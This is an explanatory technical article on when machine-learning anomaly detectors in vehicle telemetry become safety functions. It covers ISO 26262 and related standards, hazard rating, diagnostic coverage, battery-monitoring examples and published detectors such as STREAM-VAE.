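# Machine-learning anomaly detection in vehicle telemetry as a safety function: what assurance would require

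## What vehicle anomaly detectors do and when they become safety functions

Anomaly detection in vehicle telemetry is the automatic search for unusual patterns in time-stamped readings from a vehicle's sensors and control units, such as speed, brake torque, cell voltage and engine temperature. A detector compares recent readings with a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when they differ enough. Engineers can write this model by hand as fixed limits on single signals. A machine-learning detector instead learns its model from recorded driving, so it can detect unusual combinations of signals that each look harmless alone.

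Most published detectors are built for maintenance and look for a failing part before it strands the vehicle. Some manufacturers also connect battery monitors to actions that protect people, and in those systems people can be hurt if the detector misses a fault. It helps to use "detector" for the whole function, from the model through the alarm to whatever the alarm triggers, because even an excellent model prevents nothing if it only sends a text message that nobody reads.

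### From the sensor to the alarm

Take the engine temperature of a truck. A sensor in the engine turns heat into a voltage. The engine's electronic control unit, a small dedicated computer, converts the voltage into a reading and uses it for its own purposes, such as running the fan. It also broadcasts the reading on the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a vehicle's control units exchange messages. Each message carries an identifier for the quantity and the value itself. Anything on the bus can listen, including a data logger. That is how Hojjati, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *EngineAD*, obtained six months of readings from thirteen engine sensors on each of 25 trucks, all of one model. (Network-intrusion detection uses similar methods on the same bus to catch attackers rather than faults, and lies outside the scope here.)

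The reading can go from the bus to an on-board monitor or to the manufacturer's servers. An on-board monitor receives the data immediately and connects directly to the vehicle's controls, but it has little computing power. For that reason, *ECoLAD* (2026) compares how well ten detectors perform as computing power is reduced. A server has ample computing power and can compare one vehicle with thousands of others of the same type, but using one adds delay.

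China's standard for the remote monitoring of electric vehicles, *GB/T 32960.3-2025* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, gives an idea of the delay in remote monitoring. Reports of vehicle data, including battery voltages and temperatures, may come up to 30 seconds apart. Around a serious alarm, the sampling period must be one second or less, starting 30 seconds before the fault. After the driver switches off the high-voltage system, battery monitoring must continue at least once a second for an hour. If the connection fails, the sender stores up to seven days of data and transmits it later.

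Whether such a delay matters depends on the fault. Safety engineers call the time between a fault and a possible hazardous event, if nothing intervenes, the fault-tolerant time interval. A server that receives data from a car every 30 seconds cannot help with a hazard that develops in five seconds, but it may work well for a slow one. According to The Korea Times' *Hyundai, Kia unveil tech for battery management system* (2024), recent Hyundai and Kia models have a function that can identify tiny short circuits in a battery days or even weeks before they become serious. *STREAM-VAE* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2025) presents a detector developed at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University for both onboard and fleet use. The model is meant to be compact enough to run in the vehicle, with scores steady enough that one method of setting the alarm works across a fleet.

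### Learning what is normal

These detectors usually learn only from healthy vehicles because faults are rare and usually unlabelled. *ECoLAD* uses a recording of 19 signals from one vehicle over 80,000 time points, and labelled anomalies make up about 2% of it. Labelling also takes skilled work. For *EngineAD*, technicians reviewed sensor traces and maintenance reports to decide which periods pointed to a developing defect. Engineers also don't foresee every fault. Jain and Tarey (2023), in *Anomaly Detection for Early Failure Identification on Automotive Field Data*, point out that a problem missed at the design stage has no fault code, so a system that looks only for known codes will miss it.

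In principle, a detector that learns only normal behaviour avoids both difficulties. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) trains its detector only on normal stretches of data and uses the labels only to evaluate the results.

In an invented example, an engineer records 100 five-minute stretches of engine data from a healthy truck and computes their average. Each stretch then gets an anomaly score, which measures how unlike normal behaviour it is. Here the score is the distance from the average, one of nine methods that Hojjati and colleagues compare. Ninety-five of the 100 stretches score below 3.0, so the engineer sets the threshold at 3.0, and the detector raises an alarm for any score above it. Hojjati and colleagues use the same 95% rule for several of their detectors.

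When the truck is in service, a blocked injector produces a score of 5.1 and correctly triggers an alarm. A long climb with a heavy trailer on a hot day produces 3.6, which triggers a false alarm because nothing has broken. A coolant pump that is slowly losing pressure produces 2.7, so the detector raises no alarm and misses the fault. If the pump's score passes 3.0 only after the engine has overheated, that also counts as a missed fault, because the alarm comes too late to prevent the harm.

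A threshold of 2.5 would have caught the pump but raised more false alarms. Calibration means setting the threshold, or rescaling the score, so that alarms come at an intended rate. The 95% rule implies one false alarm in every twenty healthy stretches. A truck that runs eight hours a day produces 96 stretches, so it would raise nearly five false alarms daily, which is tolerable in a benchmark but too many for a dashboard. That figure holds only if future healthy driving resembles the 100 stretches in the training data. On another truck, or on the same truck in winter, the real rate may be one in five or one in two hundred. Calibration drift is the departure of the real alarm rate from the intended one.

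Training a detector on normal data requires someone to establish that the data are normal. Jain and Tarey, working with a fleet of more than 40 electric load-carrying vehicles, removed every vehicle with a logged fault code and checked that the rest behaved alike. They concede that unknown faults are hard to remove. Any fault left in the training data becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

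An alarm therefore means little more than that the data look unlike the training data. Jain and Tarey found that their vehicles' readings fell into two separate groups, one for lifting a load and one for driving without a load, and they built a model for each. If they had overlooked the lifting, a healthy vehicle lifting a load would have looked faulty. They want an expert to confirm each anomaly before anyone treats it as a likely failure. It matters more for safety that a dangerous fault triggers no alarm if its signals stay within the normal range.

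### Three uses of one alarm

In maintenance, the alarm goes to a technician, who has time to compare the data with the vehicle's history and decide whether to call the vehicle in. A false alarm takes up an hour of the technician's time, and a missed fault leads to a breakdown that would also have happened without the detector.

An alarm can also go to the driver. GM's diagnostic software for the Chevrolet Bolt electric car puts a message on the driver's display, a spokesperson told Electrek (2023), and the owner should then contact a dealer to have the battery or a module replaced. Protection then depends on someone noticing the message, understanding it and acting in time. Safety engineers call this controllability, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines as the avoidance of harm through timely reactions of the people involved. Each false alarm probably reduces controllability a little,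 since drivers learn which messages they can ignore.

Some vehicles act on an anomaly themselves. The battery monitors in Hyundai and Kia cars measure voltage, current, temperature and insulation resistance during charging and parking. When they find a problem, they can limit the charging rate or cut the power, and the system alerts a remote support centre, the fire station and the owner, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Trade, Industry and Energy Award*. The on-board part works without the cloud, but the two companies are also developing server-based diagnostics that use physical and machine-learning models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Kia Electric Vehicles, Real-Time Battery Monitoring*.

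When a detector acts automatically, the harm from a false alarm depends on the action. Stopping a charging session needlessly annoys the owner, but cutting the power of a moving car can cause a crash, so the detector is itself a hazard. Jain and Tarey expect a detector to move from expert confirmation to automatic operation once it has proved accurate on test data. That rule is sensible for maintenance but too weak for actions that affect a moving vehicle, because average accuracy does not show how often the detector would act wrongly or in which situations.

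### When people start to rely on it

Whether a detector is a safety function depends on what people stop doing because of it, as well as on how it is used. Suppose a truck operator adds a brake anomaly detector and keeps every existing inspection. A missed fault then leaves drivers no worse off than they were without the detector. If, after a quiet year, the operator relies on the detector to double the time between inspections, a missed fault can lead to a crash that the old schedule would have prevented. The detector has then become a safety function, even though its software is unchanged and its output still goes to the maintenance desk. A useful test is to ask which safeguards the operator would have to restore if the detector were removed.

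GM's handling of the Bolt, after battery fires in some of the cars, is a public example of such a substitution. In a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, GM asks owners who do not yet have diagnostic software to limit charging to 90%, avoid running the battery low, and park outside. Owners who installed an update that capped the charge at 80% could again park in garages and charge indoors overnight, according to InsideEVs' *Chevy Bolt Software Update To Limit Charge To 80%, Drop Restrictions*. The advanced diagnostic software also holds the charge at 80% at first, but GM says on its owner page, *Bolt EV and Bolt EUV*, that the limit will return to 100% after about 6,200 miles if the software detects no anomalies.

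So GM first replaced the owners' precautions with a charge cap and a monitor, then removed the cap if the monitor raised no alarm. After that, a defective cell that the software did not detect sits in a fully charged battery, quite possibly in a garage attached to a house. The argument is the same whether the software learned its model from data or an engineer wrote it.

GM made that decision explicitly. People can also come to rely on a detector without anyone deciding that they should, as when a driver ignores a faint smell because the dashboard shows no warning. This kind of reliance is harder to guard against because nobody approves it.

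### Broken, or working and not good enough

Once people rely on a detector, safety engineering terms apply to it. Volpe, the US Department of Transportation's research centre, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The main standard is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Engineers choose the level based on the severity of the possible injuries, how often vehicles are in the situation where the hazard arises, and controllability. If the risk is low enough, the requirement gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management suffices.

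A safety mechanism is a function that detects or controls faults to reach or keep a safe state, such as a battery disconnected from the car. Engineers rate it by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that it detects or controls. A detector that people rely on to catch defective cells does the job of a safety mechanism. If the detector stops working in a car with a healthy battery, nobody notices. Harm occurs only if the battery also develops an independent fault. Ansys lists this combination as a dual-point failure, and it is why safety mechanisms themselves need checking.

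Relying on a detector requires a written safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a monitor like GM's, the safety case would have to justify allowing a full charge after 6,200 miles without an alarm. That depends on how many defective cells the software would have missed over that distance.

The truck's detector might miss the coolant pump fault because of a malfunction, such as a broken wire or a software bug that freezes the score at zero. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. The detector might also miss the fault while working as designed, because the score was 2.7 and the threshold 3.0. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards of this second kind, which come from insufficient specification or performance. Most faults that a learned detector misses are probably of this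 kind. Installing a second copy of the same equipment, the usual remedy for malfunctions, would not help, because the copy would also compute 2.7.

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 fits a telemetry detector exactly. ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms, chiefly emergency intervention and automated driving. Its scope also covers communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, which would include some server-side detectors. Both standards exclude fire unless the electronics cause it directly, through a malfunction for ISO 26262 or through the intended function for ISO 21448. A fire that starts in a badly made cell has a chemical cause, and the monitor only failed to detect it. One could argue that a monitor that raises the charge limit to 100% has helped to cause the fire, and for software like GM's that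 seems right. The argument is much weaker for software that only monitors the battery, even if owners have moved their cars back into the garage because of it.

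## Deciding what the detector is relied on for

A team that follows ISO 26262 has to put in writing what it relies on a detector for. It defines the system it is building, lists and rates the ways that system could hurt someone, and sets safety goals for the serious ones. It then divides the work of meeting those goals among the system's parts. A detector receives a safety requirement only at this last step, if at all.

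Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, argue that safety work on a learned component has to start from the whole vehicle function, not from the software unit that contains the model. Their example is lane detection, but the advice suits anomaly detectors at least as well, because unusual data are not in themselves a hazard. Before anyone trains a model, somebody has to decide which faults matter, what harm each could do and how soon.

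### Defining the item

In ISO 26262, an "item" is the system, or group of systems, that provides a function of the vehicle. The examples below are two items with invented figures.

In electric power steering, a sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, and a control unit sets how much a motor helps. If the sensor signal suddenly jumps, the motor can steer the car by itself within milliseconds. In a battery pack, a cell with a manufacturing defect can develop an internal short circuit that grows for days before the cell overheats and catches fire.

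The steering item consists of a sensor, a control unit, a motor and the wiring between them. The boundary of the battery item is harder to draw. It contains the cells, the voltage and temperature sensors, the battery's control unit and the relays that connect the pack to the car. If the detector runs on a server, the item also needs the car's modem, the mobile network, the server and perhaps a person who reads alarms. A team that leaves the network outside the boundary is assuming that it always works, which is false for a car parked for a week in an underground garage with no signal.

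### Rating the hazards

Next, in the hazard analysis and risk assessment, the team combines each malfunction with a driving situation and rates the result on three scales: severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 (practically never in this situation) to E4 (in it very often), and controllability from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (hard or impossible). If none of the ratings is zero, the three numbers are added to find the ASIL. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum means ordinary quality management (QM).

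| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering motor turns the wheels by itself on a main road | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Battery fire at night in a garage attached to a house | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Detector wrongly cuts drive power in fast traffic | S3 | E3 | C2 | ASIL B |
| Detector wrongly cuts drive power in a parked car | S0 | E4 | C0 | none |

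Another team could justify different numbers, and controllability is the most disputed because it depends on what drivers would do. The battery row also stretches the scope of the standard, which excludes chemical fires. A team can still use the method for that row, or it can rate only the software's decision to raise the charge limit.

ISO 26262 requires the team to rate the item as if its planned safety mechanisms did not exist, a rule that is easy to break with a detector. The team may not rate the garage fire as controllable on the grounds that the detector will wake the family, because that rating would lower the safety requirements on the detector itself.

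Each serious event then gets a safety goal, such as "the steering motor shall not turn the wheels without the driver's demand". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the team assigns the ASIL to the safety goal, and every requirement derived from the goal inherits it. So "an ASIL B anomaly detector" means little until someone names the goal and the requirement.

The requirements for the battery might be as follows. The control unit measures every cell's voltage once a minute. The detector flags a defective cell within three days of the start of the defect. The control unit caps the charge within a minute of a flag. It also caps the charge if the server has received nothing from the car for a day, because a detector with no data raises no alarms and so looks from outside the same as one monitoring a healthy car.

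The false-alarm rows of the table also lead to requirements. The safety goal "no unwanted loss of drive power in traffic" limits what the detector may trigger and when. The team could let an alarm open the battery relays only at standstill, and allow nothing stronger than a warning and a gradual power reduction while the car moves. That would weaken the protection if a real fault turned into a fire at speed. The team has to compromise on both goals, and it is better to do so here than to leave it to whoever later tunes the threshold.

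### Fitting the alarm into the time available

The time to detect a fault plus the time to react must fit inside the fault-tolerant time interval. Suppose the steering system's interval is 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 1.8 metres. If switching off the motor takes 20 milliseconds, 30 remain for detection.

Many learned detectors score a window of recent readings rather than a single reading. After a fault, a 100-sample window takes 10 seconds to fill with post-fault data at 10 samples per second (10 Hz), and 1 second at 100 Hz. Filling it in 30 milliseconds would require sampling at more than 3,300 Hz.

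A violent fault can push a detector's score over the threshold while most of the window is still healthy. Suppose the score is the average error over the 100 samples in the window, which averages 1 in healthy driving, and the threshold is 3. If the fault raises the error of each new sample to 21, the score after *k* faulty samples is 1 + 0.2*k*, and it passes the threshold at the eleventh sample. That takes 1.1 seconds at 10 Hz and 0.11 seconds at 100 Hz. If the fault raises the error only to 4, the score is 1 + 0.03*k* and the alarm comes at the 67th sample, after 6.7 seconds at 10 Hz or 0.67 seconds at 100 Hz. Even the shortest of these times, 0.11 seconds, is too long for the steering.

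A much simpler check works for the sudden steering fault. The steering system can compare two torque sensors every millisecond and switch off the motor after three disagreements in a row. A learned telemetry detector should therefore get no credit for this fault, however good its test results.

The detector may still help earlier, because a connector that will eventually fail outright may drop its signal now and then for weeks beforehand. The final draft of ISO/TR 9839, a technical report on predictive maintenance, covers this situation (ISO, 2023). It defines a degrading fault as one that worsens over time and can cause an error or failure only after it passes a critical threshold. The definition excludes ordinary wear at the expected rate.

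ISO sets a separate time limit for handling a degrading fault. The degrading fault detection time interval runs from the fault's start to its detection, and the reaction interval runs from detection to a safe state or emergency operation. Their sum, the handling interval, may last no longer than the fault takes to become capable of causing an error. This interval is in addition to the ordinary one for handling faults, so the steering can have both a slow detector that looks for a worsening connector and a fast comparison that detects its failure.

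For the battery, suppose the defective cell becomes dangerous six days after the defect starts to grow. Sampling speed hardly matters, because 100 readings at one every 30 seconds take only 50 minutes. But if the detector needs measurements of the cell losing charge on three separate nights, detection takes three days, and a car that uploads once a day can add a fourth. If the software then caps the charge at once, the system reaches its intended state two days before the cell becomes dangerous. If the only response is a message asking the owner to visit a dealer, and the owner goes ten days later, the total is 14 days, which is eight days too late.

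The charge cap helps only if a defective cell at 80% charge is safe, or safe enough until a repair. That depends on battery chemistry, so evidence about the detector cannot settle it. The six-day interval is also hard to establish. Nobody sees an internal short circuit start in a customer's car, so engineers have to infer the interval from laboratory cells and from packs taken apart after failures. A detector that gives six days' warning on average would still not protect owners whose cells deteriorate in two days.

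### Counting the faults that get through

Diagnostic coverage puts a number on what the detector contributes:

residual rate = fault rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

ISO 26262 groups coverage into low, medium and high classes, at 60%, 90% and 99%. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous faults per hour, a fleet of one million cars that each run 400 hours a year has 40 faults a year. A battery cell can also deteriorate while the car is parked, and if the same rate applies around the clock, the fleet has about 876 faults a year.

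| Coverage | Residual rate per hour | Missed per year, driving hours only | Missed per year, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 | 350 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 88 |
| 99% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.4 | 9 |

For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for an ASIL D safety goal, covering everything in the item that could violate it. At 90% coverage, this single fault reaches that limit by itself. Cell defects are not random failures of electronic hardware, so the target is only a rough comparison for the battery. Still, it shows why a detector that catches nine faults in ten can be excellent for maintenance but too weak to protect against a garage fire.

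Coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the detector catches, so each kind of fault counts in proportion to how often it occurs in service. If 70% of dangerous cell faults come from a defect that the detector catches 99% of the time, and the other 30% from one that it catches half the time, its coverage is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 84%, which falls in the low class. A test set made up mostly of the first defect would give a much higher figure. Late alarms count as misses, so a coverage figure is incomplete without a deadline. Supporting a claim of 99% coverage takes hundreds of recorded faults.

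### Three ways to build the detector in

An advisory detector has no safety credit: it informs people, and an independent system prevents the harm. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes one for ships that refuel with hydrogen. Two learned models estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammability limit, whatever the models predict. Both systems may read the same sensors, and a fault in the learned part can at worst prompt an unnecessary action.

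They classify the design with a scheme from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the technical report TR 5469. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One axis of the scheme is the usage level, which depends on the role of the AI:

- A1: part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions
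- A2: part of such a system without automated decisions, for example as a diagnostic
- B1 and B2: only a tool during development
- C: outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it
- D: outside the safety function, with no effect on it because engineers have separated the two

Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to level D, which seems too lenient. The technical report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the hydrogen forecast is meant to let operators step in before the shutdown. An advisory detector that brings trucks into the workshop earlier also reduces how often their last protection has to act, so it belongs in level C. It can stay there only while its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The truck operator who doubled the time between inspections made that failure critical, so the detector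 no longer belongs in level C.

ISO/TR 9839 includes the reaction in predictive maintenance, along with detecting the fault and predicting the remaining useful life. Without a dependable reaction, an alarm has no fault-handling interval to compare with the time available, so it can't support a safety goal.

The second arrangement puts a learned detector beside fixed physical limits, such as a maximum cell temperature. It is usually sensible, but its benefit is easy to miscalculate. Suppose dangerous faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limits catch 90% of them and the detector catches 60%. If their misses are independent and either can trigger the reaction, the residual rate is 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the detector catches only faults that the limits also catch, the rate stays at 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same as with the limits alone, and the detector adds only false alarms.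 The detector's value therefore depends on how many of the faults missed by the limits it catches, or how much earlier it detects the others.

Their independence is doubtful when both read the same voltage sensor, as they usually will. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text lists diversity in training data, labelling rules, development teams and sensing as ways to reduce shared failures. Flehmig and colleagues check the format, range and integrity of the data before it reaches their models, and use a separate monitor to look for inputs unlike the training data. A vehicle detector needs both the check and the monitor, because a frozen sensor's readings can look normal.

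The detector alone should be able to cap the charge, but only the fixed limits should be able to open the relays and disconnect the battery. Requiring the limits and the detector to agree before disconnecting would make false disconnections rarer, but coverage would fall to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and the residual rate would rise to 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, worse than with the limits alone.

ISO 26262 also lets a team split a requirement between independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can become ASIL D for the fixed limits and QM for the learned detector, so the detector is not relied on for safety, or it can become ASIL B for each. The even split gives the detector a safety role, but the team must then develop it to ASIL B and show that it is independent of the fixed limits.

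A detector is hardest to assure when it is the only protection against a hazard, and this can happen by accident. A battery may have both a learned detector and a temperature limit, but if the limit trips after a cell is already burning, only the detector can prevent the fire, even though the system diagram shows two layers of protection.

If such a detector acts automatically, its usage level is A1. The scheme also assigns a technology class, which determines what assurance methods are available. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps. For class III, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text states that no suitable methods were known when it was published, at every usage level except D. The text also states that deep learning models are more likely to fall in class II or III. A detector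 that measures distance from an average would be easier to review, though its developers would still have to show that dangerous faults produce large distances.

At every level except D, the scheme also permits learning only during development. This rules out a detector that keeps retraining itself on its own vehicle, even if retraining is the best way to cope with differences between vehicles.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, Steimers and Bömer, of a German occupational safety institute, criticised a draft of the scheme. They objected that its usage levels ignore the actual risk of the whole system, and that its classes depend on compliance with standards that hardly deal with AI rather than on features of the technology. The published version kept both the levels and the classes. An automatic detector for a minor fault and one for a garage fire can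 fall in the same cell of its table, so the scheme cannot replace the hazard analysis.

The older standards give little direction on AI. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, has its own scale of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 recommends against AI at SIL 2 and above, while ISO 26262 does not mention AI. *AI at work* (2021) describes the IEC 61508 entry more narrowly, as a row about using AI for error correction, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. A detector that only raises alarms corrects no errors, so the advice may not apply to it. ISO 26262 still gives a team little freedom, because the team must produce every document the standard requires or argue why it can leave one out, as Radlak and colleagues point out.

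ISO/TR 9839 leaves more room for machine learning. ISO includes machine learning in its definition of predictive maintenance, whether it runs in the vehicle or remotely, and the report has a clause on evaluating the diagnostic coverage of predictive mechanisms. The report covers degrading faults in safety-related electrical and electronic hardware. Most of it is about semiconductors, but ISO expects the concepts to apply to other hardware. A steering control unit fits this scope easily, but a battery cell fits less well. For the machine learning itself, ISO refers developers to TR 5469, which offers no route to assuring a class III model in a safety role.

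A successor to TR 5469, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is under development. Part 1 will contain requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which collects examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. ISO is also revising ISO 26262, with comments on a working draft of its vocabulary due by 3 March 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, already covers AI in road vehicles. A team starting now would be wise to record its reasons for each choice, since the rules may change before the vehicle reaches customers.

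### A learned safety mechanism for warning lights

One published example of a learned detector in a real safety role examines images, not telemetry. A digital dashboard draws its warning lights, and a software error can omit or garble the one for failed brakes. The usual protection is a checksum, a number that the system computes from the pixels and compares with a stored value. If the dashboard blends the light into a moving map, the checksum changes even though the driver can still see the light clearly.

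*Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (Bürkle, Oboril and Scholl, 2024) describes a replacement built at Intel. The monitor crops the area around the light and passes it through the first layer of ResNet-18, a neural network already trained to recognise images, to get a long list of numbers, *f*, that describes edges and colours. It compresses *f* with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which correct pictures vary, and then expands the result to *f″*. For a correct picture, *f″* is almost the same as *f*, but for a corrupted one it lacks whatever lies outside those directions. The anomaly score is the size of the difference, ‖*f″* − *f*‖.

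The monitor's compression was fitted on 4,000 correct pictures of each warning light. Its threshold is 2.1 times the highest score among the correct pictures in a separate test set. The monitor can average its scores over the last 60 frames, about one second, so that a flicker does not trigger it. A lasting error still shows up within that second, which is acceptable for a warning light but would be too slow for steering.

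Bürkle and colleagues tested the monitor by injecting eight kinds of error, such as missing parts, wrong colours and excessive transparency. It raised no false alarms. It passed 1,420 degraded pictures, whose defects they judged too slight to affect a driver's understanding. Much of the result depends on that judgement, which did not come from tests with drivers.

They then searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which started with 1,000 corrupted pictures and evolved them to find one that the monitor would accept. It found none in 10,000 generations against the version that used all the features together, but succeeded in fewer than 100 against a version that accepted a picture if any single feature looked right. Bürkle and colleagues suggest the less demanding settings for a light such as the high-beam indicator and the full version for the brake warning, which applies hazard analysis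 to the model's design.

While a light is off, the monitor can also test itself by scoring stored pictures and comparing the results with saved references. This catches corrupted memory or a broken calculation, but not kinds of error the model can't detect. Bürkle and colleagues acknowledge that safety evidence is harder to produce for the monitor than for a checksum, which engineers can prove will catch every single-pixel error.

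This is a favourable case because a missed fault does harm only if the brakes have failed while the displayed icon is wrong. A false alarm also does almost no harm, because the dashboard can respond by redrawing a standard icon on a plain background, where the checksum works again. The designers also know what a correct brake light looks like and can draw any number of wrong ones. A battery team has no comparable reference for a healthy cell and cannot make thousands of realistic defective cells on demand.

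## Building a detector from vehicle data

The engineer building a detector has to choose how to measure the difference between new data and recordings of healthy vehicles. Most published detectors score a reading by how rare it is or by how badly a model forecasts or reconstructs it.

### Rarity, forecast error and reconstruction error

A histogram detector scores how rare a reading is. It counts how often each signal falls into each range of values during healthy driving. For each signal in a new reading, it looks up the share *p* of healthy values in the same range. It then adds up ln(1/*p*) across the signals, so rare values raise the score much more than common ones.

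This method is fast, but it scores each signal separately. Suppose a car's front left wheel stood still in 20% of healthy readings, mostly at traffic lights, and each wheel turned at motorway speed in 10% of them. A healthy motorway reading scores ln 10 + ln 10, or 4.6. If the front wheel locks at motorway speed while the rear wheel keeps turning, the reading scores ln 5 + ln 10, or 3.9. The locked wheel scores lower than healthy driving because each value is common and only the combination is wrong.

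An isolation forest also scores rarity, but it can use combinations of signals. It cuts the data at a random value of a random signal and repeats this until the reading is separated from all the others. Unusual readings need few cuts, so a low average number of cuts over many repetitions gives a high score. Two cuts can isolate the locked wheel, one separating the readings with a slow front wheel and the other picking out those that also have a fast rear wheel. Both methods usually score each reading by itself, so they miss a temperature that is normal in value but has risen too fast, unless the engineer adds the rate of change as a signal.

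A forecasting detector predicts the next reading from recent ones and uses the error as its score. A temperature that jumps five degrees between readings produces a large error, but one that rises by a hundredth of a degree per reading produces almost none, because the forecast starts from a reading that is already too high. Fault-free driving can also cause large errors, for example during gear changes or the move from city streets to a motorway, according to Özer and colleagues. Some forecasters, such as the graph deviation network (GDN), also predict each signal from related ones, so a front wheel that locks while a rear wheel keeps turning produces a large error.

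A reconstruction detector compresses a stretch of data, expands it again and scores the difference from the original. The warning-light monitor built at Intel does this with principal component analysis, while an autoencoder uses a neural network. A detector trained only on healthy data should rebuild healthy data well and faults badly. But if it compresses the data too little, it can learn to copy any input, so faults also get low scores.

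### STREAM-VAE, step by step

STREAM-VAE, the detector from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, belongs to the reconstruction family. It is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns its input into a noisy internal code and rebuilds the input from that code. For each reading *x* it outputs an expected value *x̂* and a standard deviation *σ*. The anomaly score is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one reading is

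score = ½ ln(2π*σ*²) + (*x* − *x̂*)² / (2*σ*²)

Such a detector can miss faults if the network learns too large a *σ*. Suppose the expected speed is 50 km/h and the sensor reports 58. If *σ* is 2 km/h, the reading scores 9.6, compared with 1.6 for a perfect match. If the network learns a *σ* of 8 km/h, the same reading scores 3.5 and a perfect match scores 3.0, so the fault barely raises the score. Özer and colleagues argue that vehicle data lead ordinary VAEs to learn a large *σ* because one internal code has to describe both slow drifts, such as a warming battery, and fast spikes, such as a sudden press of the pedal. Most of their design aims to keep *σ* small.

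A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, reads a window of 100 consecutive readings of eight signals, both forwards and backwards. It produces a code of 64 numbers for each time step. Each code has more numbers than the eight readings it describes, so its size does not stop the network from copying faults. The copying is limited by noise in the code and by a training penalty that pulls the code towards a standard bell curve. A controller adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

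Next, the encoder separates slow from fast changes with a moving average. At each step, the average keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new reading, though training can adjust this split. If a signal sits at 10 and jumps to 20 for one reading, the average moves only to 11, a difference of 9. If the signal drifts steadily from 10 to 20 over 100 readings, the average stays within 0.9 of it. STREAM-VAE applies the average to its learned features instead of the raw signals. The average goes down a drift path and the difference down a spike path. Each path has its own attention layer, which lets every time step draw on the other time steps most relevant to it. A learned gate blends the two results.

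The decoder handles driving modes with a mixture of experts. For every signal and time step, it computes several candidate values and mixes them with weights that add up to one. When a car leaves town for the motorway, the weights can shift from one candidate to another without changing *σ*. The network is trained without driving-mode labels, so the experts need not match any modes an engineer would recognise.

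For short events, the decoder computes a separate correction for each signal, called the event residual, from the change in the code between one time step and the next. It sets corrections below a learned limit to zero and shrinks larger ones by the limit. With a limit of 0.5, a correction of 0.3 becomes zero and one of 2.0 becomes 1.5. The correction is therefore zero most of the time.

A stab at the pedal and a loose connector can both cause a spike, and if the network reconstructs both spikes well, both score low. Özer and colleagues measured how much each component reduced the reconstruction error on windows with faults. The spike path helped most with spikes, and both paths helped with drifts. They take this as evidence that the components work as intended, but other things being equal, the network gives a lower anomaly score to a fault it reconstructs better.

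### Results on injected faults

Özer and colleagues collected 40,000 records of eight signals from a fleet of test vehicles over several days. The signals are brake torque, battery current, two versions of the accelerator position, steering speed, vehicle speed and the speeds of two wheels. At ten readings a second, the records would cover little more than an hour of driving.

The original drives had no faults, so every fault in the data is synthetic. A simulator altered short stretches of related signals, always within their valid ranges, to create spikes, drifts, level shifts, jumps in variance, flat lines and broken correlations between signals. The altered stretches make up 3,574 records, or 8.94% of the total.

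The main measure of quality is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which does not require choosing an alarm threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faulty records that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUC-PR summarises performance across all thresholds in one number between 0 and 1. Random scores give an AUC-PR equal to the share of faulty records, which is about 0.09 here if the test portion has the same mix as the whole dataset.

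STREAM-VAE scored 0.532, averaged over five training runs. GDN scored 0.498, the best pure forecaster 0.479 and the isolation forest 0.133. The comparison looks fair in one important respect, since every method had 20 trials to find good settings. However, STREAM-VAE's lead over GDN is about the size of the variation between its training runs, and Anomaly Transformer beat it by 0.462 to 0.430 on a public dataset of server measurements.

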